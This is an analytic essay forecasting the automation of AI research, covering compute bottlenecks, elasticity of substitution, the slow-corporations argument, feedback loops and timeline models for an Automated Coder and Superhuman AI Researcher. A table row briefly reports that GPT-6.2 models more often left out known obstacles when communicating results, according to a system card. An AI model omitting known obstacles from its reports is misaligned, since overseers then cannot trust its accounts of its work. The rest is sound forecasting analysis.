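People who expect a short lag can reply that labs may hardly have tried to improve experimental taste yet. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that labs may not be training for it directly, in which case the progress so far is a by-product of general improvement. Their benchmark also shows that such taste can be scored. At $282 an attempt, 10,000 practice attempts would cost about $2.8 million, which a frontier company could easily afford. Each attempt might take days, but a lab could run many at once.

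This reply is convincing for designing experiments on small problems, but much less so for choosing the problems. A lab can build hundreds of small exercises, but it learns only a few times a year whether an idea improves a frontier model. It could instead train a model on records of its past decisions, having the model predict which of its researchers' ideas had worked. That might teach the model to choose well among familiar kinds of ideas, but the records would contain little about ideas the researchers rejected or never had.

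The Automation Index gives some support for a short lag. On the logistic curve from the uplift calculation, a rise from 1% to 26% takes about 3.5 times the width w. If models gained between 15 and 30 points a year, w would be about 2 to 4 points, less than half what Kokotajlo's estimate for coding implies. That would mean the easy and hard tasks are close in difficulty, and models would soon be able to do the hard ones. But staff also had to learn to delegate, and probably gave Claude work in August that it could have led months earlier, so the tasks are probably more spread out than the calculation suggests. The index also contains no information about when Claude will reach AL5.

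Toner and colleagues thought there was too little evidence in January 2026 to forecast how automated AI research would develop. TasteVal and *RSI Arena* have since provided some of that evidence. Their results mostly support people who expect rapid progress, but they cover experiments and engineering, where both camps already expected AI to improve. A forecaster should expect the human role in designing experiments to shrink quickly, but should allow anything from months to several years for the human role in choosing what to study to do the same. That range would narrow if people stepped in far less often on OpenAI's day-long tasks, or if there were a benchmark in which models choose the problem and somebody later finds out whether the choice was good.

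| Stage | Best evidence | Remaining human role |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to study | OpenAI says people still set priorities; no benchmark here tests the choice of a research programme | Choosing questions, dividing computing power, deciding what to scale up |
| Designing experiments | The best model needed less than half the computing power of the best human attempts, in Jaffe and Sherburn's test | Defining the problem and a measure of success |
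| Building code and datasets | All ten agents produced a working assistant, in Huang and colleagues' experiment | Specifying the work and stepping in on longer tasks |
| Running experiments | The same agents fixed many of their own failures over six days | Maintaining the cluster and settling conflicts over it |
| Analysing results | Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a gain, according to Jaffe and Sherburn | Judging whether a result is real and what to do about it |
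| Communicating results | GPT-6.2 models more often left out known obstacles, in the system card that Zvi quotes | Checking important claims against the records |

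## Allowing for limits on computing power for experiments

If AI took over every human role in research, a lab would have much more labour but no more chips. Researchers learn mainly from experiments, and experiments need chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs used 10%.

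Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and its researchers have 300 ideas worth testing. Ten times as many researchers might have 3,000 ideas, but the lab could still run only 100 experiments. It would benefit from having more ideas to choose from, but choosing better experiments is unlikely to make progress ten times as fast.

The most informative experiments also use the most computing power. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so labs want to test important ideas near full scale. These tests need more computing power as models grow. If a lab's stock of chips and its largest training run both grow fourfold, it can run no more near-full-scale tests than before.

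Chips that run AI workers aren't available for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That share can't have been above 1% at the start, so it may still be modest.

### A formula for labour and chips

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 in a lab without AI help. The pace of progress is then

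progress = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, and a is the weight on labour. At the starting point, 1% more labour makes progress about a% faster. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, L^a × K^(1−a). Earlier calculations converted labour uplift into progress using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, which is this case with a = 0.55.

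If K stays at 1, the result is the progress multiplier, because the comparison is with the same lab and the same chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 (so ρ = −1), the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/L + 0.5). Doubling labour then makes progress 1.33 times as fast, ten times the labour makes it 1.82 times as fast, and unlimited labour makes it only twice as fast. Amdahl's law applies again here, because experiments don't speed up.

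With an elasticity of 1, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Ten times the labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 10 times as fast. More labour can speed up progress without limit.

The table links these figures to the share of research work that AI does, assuming AI does its share instantly and people move to the remaining work.

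| Elasticity | AI does 50% (labour 2x) | 90% (10x) | 99% (100x) | All of it (unlimited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.82x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 1.39x | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x | 10x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46x | 4.3x | 30x | No ceiling |

The elasticity matters more than anything else in the calculation at a hundred times the labour, but it hardly matters at twice the labour, so early speed-ups are little evidence of its value. The ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, from 2x at 0.5 to 16x at 0.8 and 512x at 0.9. For a forecast of the next few years, whether the elasticity is near 1 or far below it matters more than whether it is above or below 1, which is what people often argue about.

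The ceiling also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, the weight on each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight were a third, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 1.5x instead of 2x.

Running AI workers takes up some chips, which reduces K. If they use a fifth of the lab's computing power, ten times the labour gives 1.5x instead of 1.8x at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.8x instead of 3.2x at an elasticity of 1.

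### When autonomy comes before acceleration

At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, a lab could automate all of its research and still not double its pace. A forecaster comparing full autonomy with a 2x progress multiplier would find that autonomy came first, and that the multiplier might never arrive unless something else changed.

At an elasticity of 1, a 2x multiplier requires four times the labour, which the lab has once AI does 75% of the work. A 3x multiplier requires AI to do 89%. Research therefore accelerates greatly while people still do a substantial share of it, and how long they keep that share depends on how hard the remaining tasks are. At an elasticity of 0.8, a 3x multiplier requires AI to do 93% of the work, which is still short of autonomy but closer to it.

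A low elasticity also delays autonomy. If the last human-only tasks would take two years to automate at the ordinary pace, a lab that can't exceed a 2x speedup would still need at least a year. This weakens the usual argument for a centaur phase of only months, which is that faster progress will soon automate those tasks. Scarce chips therefore prolong the period of human involvement and make the speedup during it much smaller.

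Long training runs could have a similar effect. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that a run can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence on how much this delay limits progress. A lab can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. But if models need a new training run to learn a difficult skill, even an AI that thinks very fast may have to wait for its successor to be trained.

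### Why the estimates disagree

The main attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies gave two answers, and a forecaster would reach opposite conclusions from them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy much more computing per researcher when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute. The relationship they estimated is

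ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of computing) + a constant

When K was raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. When K was the number of near-full-scale experiments, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

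The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. But suppose a near-full-scale experiment also comes to need 1,000 times as much computing over the same period. Each experiment is then 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the lab runs a tenth as many per researcher. The elasticity measured in experiments is ln 0.1 / ln 0.01, or 0.5.

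So the disagreement is mostly about how much computing power researchers need for informative experiments. The higher estimate applies if experiments using a fixed amount of computing power are as informative as they were ten years ago, and the lower one applies if experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that research computing was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went on experiments that year suggests a very different ratio, perhaps because it counts experiments more broadly. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes in it could distort both results. The lower estimate is especially uncertain because it relies on the number of near-full-scale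 experiments, which is the ratio of research computing to training computing. Fixing that ratio amounts to assuming that the number never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered their first estimate to 1.49, and pricing computing differently lowered it to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar. But 0.89 is below 1, and in their theory an elasticity below 1 makes an intelligence explosion (runaway growth in the quality of algorithms) implausible. Their description is fair for a forecast of moderate speed-ups, because with equal weights and ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.89 gives 2.9x, close to the 3.2x at exactly 1.

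Later work has not resolved the question. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed and want more data from companies.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a newer figure of 0.61, but takes it from an Epoch AI model instead of estimating it independently. The figure mainly concerns how easily one research task can replace another. The computing power in Tadepalli's model runs AI workers, and the model leaves out chips for experiments, so forecasters can't use the figure to judge how badly a shortage of those chips would hold research back.

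Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be useful. Doubling only one input should give a speedup of 1.33x if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.41x if it is 1, and managers can't judge so small a difference. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases better, although managers would have less experience to draw on.

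### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect fast progress reply that better researchers need less computing power for each discovery. According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, this is the scenario's answer to the computing bottleneck, and better algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. But labs found those algorithms while their supply of chips was growing rapidly. The research let them do more with each chip, but it is unclear how much of it would have succeeded without more chips.

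Choosing better experiments is the most promising way to save computing power. The best model on TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental judgement, had a compute multiplier of 2.3. If a whole lab achieved the same multiplier, K would effectively rise to 2.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour would then give 3.7x instead of 1.8x, and the ceiling would rise from 2x to 4.6x. An AI with good experimental judgement could therefore speed up research substantially even if labour and chips were poor substitutes.

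However, the 2.3 figure comes from small problems. Judgement about large models may depend on having seen many large experiments, which are scarce.

Labs could also get more out of limited computing power by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a lab can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. Labs already rely on such predictions, so this approach would speed up research further only if the predictions improved. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and think further research might improve the predictions.

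The main objection is that some improvements barely show up in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, have reduced the computation needed by about 1.5x a year at small scale but 2.5x a year at the frontier. In an extreme version of this pattern, algorithms and computing power have to grow together. For example, capability might equal T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 has no effect until the lab has more chips.

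Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation for the same evidence. Labs expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at larger scales. If their chip supply stopped growing, they might instead look for methods that worked better at their current scale, and an automated workforce would have plenty of time to search.

Fewer bugs would also save computing power. Suppose crashes, faulty code and idle machines waste 30% of a lab's computing power. Eliminating that waste would give the lab 1.43 times as much useful computing, but only once. The same is true of making code run faster on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues observe that code already running at half the maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. These savings could produce a quick burst of progress early in automation, which a forecaster might mistake for a lasting change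 of pace.

### The slow-corporations argument

Many people find it hard to imagine how a lab could use ten times as much labour without more chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay for the AI Futures Project's blog, Greenblatt and Lifland ask them to imagine losing labour instead. They compare three companies that use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
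|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | Nobody above today's median | The usual mix | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp stands for a lab with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt, the main author, thinks NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argues that if losing labour slows progress that much, gaining it should speed progress up by at least as much. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20x.

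The comparison allows for extra staff duplicating each other's work by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, and SlowCorp only a fifth as many as NormalCorp. Greenblatt also accepts that a week is awkwardly short for people to get anything done, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if that seems unfair.

A more serious difficulty is that losing labour can slow progress much more than gaining it speeds progress up. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, a tenth of the labour makes progress 5.5 times slower, but ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster. So someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be barely faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland give a similar example of a wheat field, which yields far less with 100 times less water but not much more with 100 times more.

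They answer that AI research is unlikely to be at the exact point where labour stops helping. Research computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and the field has kept progressing at very different ratios of chips to people. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same chips. To the aliens, a human lab would look much like AutomatedCorp. The aliens might argue that the extra labour would be wasted, and they would apparently be wrong.

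A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations* replied that the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments, not raw computing power. The number of near-frontier experiments did not grow over that period, the commenter argued, so the ten-million-fold increase is no evidence about what happens when those experiments are scarce. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates reflect the same disagreement.

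SlowCorp might also do badly because today's research methods suit labs with today's mix of people and chips, which is no reason to expect AutomatedCorp to do well. A company that had always had very little labour would have developed methods that needed less of it, and would probably do better than a modern lab that suddenly lost most of its staff. Only the disadvantage that remained after SlowCorp adapted its methods would indicate how much AutomatedCorp would gain.

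The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that labour obviously can't matter when chips are fixed, but much weaker support for a figure of 20x, because that figure depends on an elasticity close to 1. Under Greenblatt's discount for duplicated work, having 50 times as many people is equivalent to working about 3.2 times as fast, so AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's labour before counting skill. This becomes 16x with his exponent of 0.55, but would be just under 2x with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights.

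### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress even if a lab added no staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort that produced it
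- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI
- the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, so one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The lab has needed about 15% more research effort to keep that growth going. The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises the lab's total research effort by more than 15%.

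Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual increase at 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence of any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and an uplift to people's work overstates the gain in research effort, which also depends on chips. With an uplift of 2.4x, a more plausible figure for research labour at Anthropic, the same calculation gives about 5.6% a point.

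However, an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think the increase per point has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan, Winter and colleagues also think recent models are approaching the threshold.

On the logistic curve from the uplift calculation, once AI does most of the work, each point of capability raises labour uplift by about 1/w, where w is the spread in difficulty between research tasks. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding implies a w of about 9 points, or roughly 12% more labour uplift per point. If labour has half the weight and the elasticity is 1, research effort rises by only about 6% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, w would have to be near 3 points. The increase could also become much steeper once AI can do the last tasks that only humans could do. A self-sustaining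 acceleration might therefore begin close to full autonomy, even if AI had already made progress several times faster.

A loop can speed up progress a good deal without sustaining itself. At 9% a point, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, progress could therefore settle at 2.3 times its pace without AI. A forecaster who expects the loop to fall short of 15% should still allow for a centaur phase with substantial acceleration.

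Tadepalli studies a related limit, the number of AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can run. AI can improve by becoming able to do more research tasks or by doing more work per chip on tasks it can already do. A lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only the range of tasks grows, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, progress is limited by the tasks that only humans can do.

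Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and each return has to exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where the 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. Because the model leaves out the chips that experiments need, it can only show whether a shortage of AI workers would stop the loop. His result doesn't contradict the 9% estimate, which concerns the strength of the loop so far, because his condition applies in the long run, as AI approaches full automation.

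### What METR's finding says about chips

METR found that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI. This is evidence against the strongest version of the computing-power objection, which holds that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. If that were true, AI help would have left the pace unchanged. A weaker version, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and equal weights, would still limit the speedup to 1.26x, well below the 1.6x that METR's central estimates imply for AI's contribution.

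An elasticity of 0.5 remains possible. With equal weights, a 1.6x multiplier would then require a labour uplift of 4, compared with 2.6 at an elasticity of 1. Both uplifts are far below the 12x in Anthropic's staff polls, and nobody has measured the company's labour uplift well enough to choose between the two elasticities. A multiplier clearly above 2x would rule out an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, unless AI had also reduced the computing power each experiment needs.

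METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate quantity, and more experiments could have produced some of the improvement. That would be consistent with METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of it.

METR tentatively found that no major bottleneck, including computing power, will stop Anthropic in the next 12 months, Infobae reports. But outsiders can't check the reasoning because, according to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A lab that can keep advancing may also be unable to accelerate much further. At an elasticity of 0.5, Anthropic could continue indefinitely at nearly twice the pace it would have without AI, but never reach three times that pace.

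The next few years should provide better evidence about the elasticity, because it affects progress more as uplift grows. If labour uplift at Anthropic rises to 10, the progress multiplier should be about 3 at an elasticity of 1 but still below 2 at an elasticity of 0.5. Until then, a forecaster should calculate the order of milestones separately for each elasticity and weight the results, since a single average would hide the case where autonomy comes first. A weight of a quarter on an elasticity of 0.5 or lower seems reasonable. The need for near-full-scale tests is a good reason to take an elasticity that low seriously, but the speed-up at Anthropic and the models' success at saving computing power on small problems make it less likely.

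## Extrapolating to dates and to the interval between them

A forecaster can get a date from a trend by estimating the quantity's current level, its growth rate, and the level that corresponds to the milestone. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, with coding uplift as the quantity.

### A date from three numbers

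Their simple model extrapolates coding uplift minus one, which grows roughly exponentially as long as capability rises steadily. If U is today's uplift, A the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and D the doubling time in months, then

months to Automated Coder = D × log2((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are 2x for today's uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time. Its dates are calculated from the inputs shown, and nobody has published them as forecasts.

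| Inputs | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder at 32x instead of 20x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift 4x instead of 2x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift 1.2x instead of 2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Today's uplift 1.04x instead of 2x | 44 | April 2030 |

The uplift level that corresponds to an Automated Coder affects the dates least. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, so forecasters who disagree about it can still get similar dates. The doubling time matters more because it scales the whole interval. Today's uplift has a large effect only if it is low, because subtracting one from 1.2x leaves only 0.2. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lower result from METR's later trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value.

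The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. In the first, about Claude Sonnet 4.5, a group of 30 heavy users of Claude Code reported a median uplift of 1.25x. In the second, about seven months later, the geometric mean for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. Uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, the AI Futures Project instead used the date when the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score. This increases the interval from seven months to about twelve and a half, and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly.

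The group accepts that staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. Kokotajlo's own inputs suggest that it had, since he put uplift at 2x in August, months after staff had reported 4x. If the earlier 1.25x was accurate and Mythos Preview gave 2x rather than 4x, uplift minus one grew fourfold instead of twelvefold. The doubling time would then be about 6.3 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive around November 2028. The two surveys also covered different groups and averaged their answers differently, so even the direction of the bias is hard to know.

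### From automated coding to automated research

The simple model stops at the Automated Coder, while the full AI Futures Model simulates the feedback loop and continues past it. In the full model, people and AI agents supply coding labour. Coding labour and computing power produce experiments, and research taste determines how much the lab learns from them. Effective compute rises as the lab uses what it learns to make its algorithms more efficient, and as it adds chips. With more effective compute, AI can do more of the coding and has better research taste, and the loop repeats.

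Two features of the full model shorten the final period before the Automated Coder arrives. Its automation curve has a ceiling above 100%, so the doubling time falls as the last human coding tasks disappear. Progress caused by AI also brings the next gain in capability sooner. But in August the group began requiring the simulated lab to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast acceleration after the Automated Coder less likely.

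Research taste is the remaining requirement for getting from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland both estimate that the best human taste is worth about four times as much as the median. Estimates of how fast AI's taste improves differ more. For each year of progress at the 2025 pace, Kokotajlo estimates a gain of 3 standard deviations of human taste, Halstead 2.69 and Lifland 2.3. If taste follows a bell curve, the best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an AI with median taste would need about 12 months at the 2025 pace to match that researcher on Kokotajlo's estimate, and 16 months on Lifland's. At twice that pace, it would need half as long.

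An AI's taste can improve while people still do the coding, so this stage could take less than a year after the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, about seven months after the simple model's date for the Automated Coder.

These medians are very uncertain. With Halstead's inputs, the full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He worried, among other things, that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the uplift trend. Lifland also set his dates later than the model's, mainly because an earlier version of the model had produced a date that now looks too early.

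### Time horizon and revenue as alternatives

The AI Futures Model can also estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from METR's time horizon or from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the results.

Forecasters using the time-horizon method must decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old inputs give 12.6 doublings and 69 months, and the new ones give 11 doublings and 44 months, so these two changes of judgement shorten the forecast by about two years. Kokotajlo's actual median moved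 by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Each doubling may also take less time as horizons lengthen. For an AI that can already work for a month without losing track of its task, two months might be only slightly harder. The model has a setting for this, and METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity is a good reason to give the uplift method more weight, as the group now does.

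Revenue is easier to measure than uplift. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the group extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. If the guess is ten times too low, the date shifts by the time it takes to gain 15 points, which is about a year at the recent pace. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers, which makes the method less reliable. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, but the group assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold.

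All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied. The agreement makes it less likely that one badly chosen measure has distorted the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They admit they may have subconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

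The three methods also share data and assumptions. They all use the same projection of effective compute, so if capability grows more slowly than expected, all three dates will be too early. When a company releases a model that is unusually good at coding, the time horizon, the uplift staff report and the company's revenue tend to rise together.

### A simpler model with a later date

Kwa's model, published in February 2026, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its two main equations are

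dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)))

S is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, L its human labour, C its computing power and f the share of research tasks AI can do. The first equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve. Dividing L by 1 − f represents people concentrating on the tasks AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

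The second equation is the logistic curve from the uplift calculation, with effective compute (C × S) in place of the index score. E is the midpoint, and 1/v corresponds to the width w.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which by Amdahl's law means a labour uplift of 1.33x to 2x. In the simulations, algorithmic efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 (Kwa gives both the middle and the end of the year as the date).

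The next table compares the uplift this implies with Kokotajlo's forecast. The figures for Kwa are again calculated from the midpoints of his ranges, holding the growth of effective compute constant. They cover all research labour, whereas Kokotajlo's cover only coding.

| Date | Kokotajlo, coding uplift | Kwa, research labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2x | 2.0x |
| January 2027 | 3x | 2.5x |
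| January 2028 | 12x | 4.6x |
| January 2029 | After the Automated Coder | 10x |
| January 2030 | After the Automated Coder | 23x |

Both paths pass 2x in August 2026, and the gap arises because uplift minus one doubles every 5 months in Kokotajlo's forecast but about every 9 months with Kwa's middle values. Kwa's full range for v gives doubling times from 5 to 14 months. By the arithmetic above, AI would do 99% of research tasks by September 2031. Kwa's simulations reach that level somewhat later, probably in part because computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

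Kwa's model conservatively keeps automation below 100% and assumes that plentiful AI labour on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't represent an AI whose judgement is so good that it needs far fewer experiments. It also ignores any effect of AI on the wider economy. However, Kwa sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power to 1, which favours earlier dates than the AI Futures Model's median, which works out at about 0.87.

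Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He also couldn't usefully test it on the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He is more confident that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless AI progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Kwa's inputs. His range for α is about 0.1 to 0.35, which makes extra labour much less useful than Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 does. METR's central estimates imply a progress multiplier of 1.6. With Kwa's α, that would require a labour uplift of at least 3.8x, and about 9x in the middle of the range, but uplift in the model is only about 2.2x in October 2026. Either uplift is growing much faster than the model assumes, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed in February. The second explanation seems more likely,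 because he used the 0.55 exponent in a later calculation from Anthropic's merged code. Either explanation would make the 2032 date earlier.

### What changed in November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace, which is the earlier pace plus 80% of METR's 0.9 increase. This is slightly higher than the 1.6x progress multiplier because it compares today's pace with the past pace, while the multiplier compares it with what today's pace would be without AI.

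In August, they had all thought such a fast pace was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance by November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

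They used six methods to date it:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste improves at the recent rate | July or September 2027 | Anthropic's recent pace |
| Labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff's own estimates |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 | Claude's ratings of Anthropic's work |
| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate, with or without staff's own estimates |
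| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes AI progress can accelerate without more chips |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

For the last method, the group ran the existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs where AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste already matched the median researcher's in September. At Kokotajlo's rate of improvement, and with progress at nearly twice the 2025 pace, it would match the best researcher in a thousand about six and a half months later. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs accelerated less sharply.

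The filter is less informative than its precise date suggests. Fewer than 4% of runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would pass it. Those runs may resemble the real world, or the model may be wrong in a way that makes all its runs misleading. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the missed forecast by examining both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

Somebody who fully trusted the August model should have asked how likely METR was to be wrong. Suppose METR would certainly report a 1.7-fold speed-up if there was one, and would report one by mistake 10% of the time if there wasn't. With a prior chance of 4%, METR's report would raise the probability of a real speed-up to only about 29%. In practice nobody should trust a new model that much, and it was right to revise the forecast a long way. But the example shows why a surprising measurement shouldn't completely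 replace the earlier forecast.

These dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. That may prove wrong, and the authors themselves want an industry-wide pause. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. A six-month halt at the start of 2027 would move a September 2027 date to about March 2028. It would also lengthen the centaur phase by six months, because companies' existing AI would keep helping their researchers with whatever work continued.

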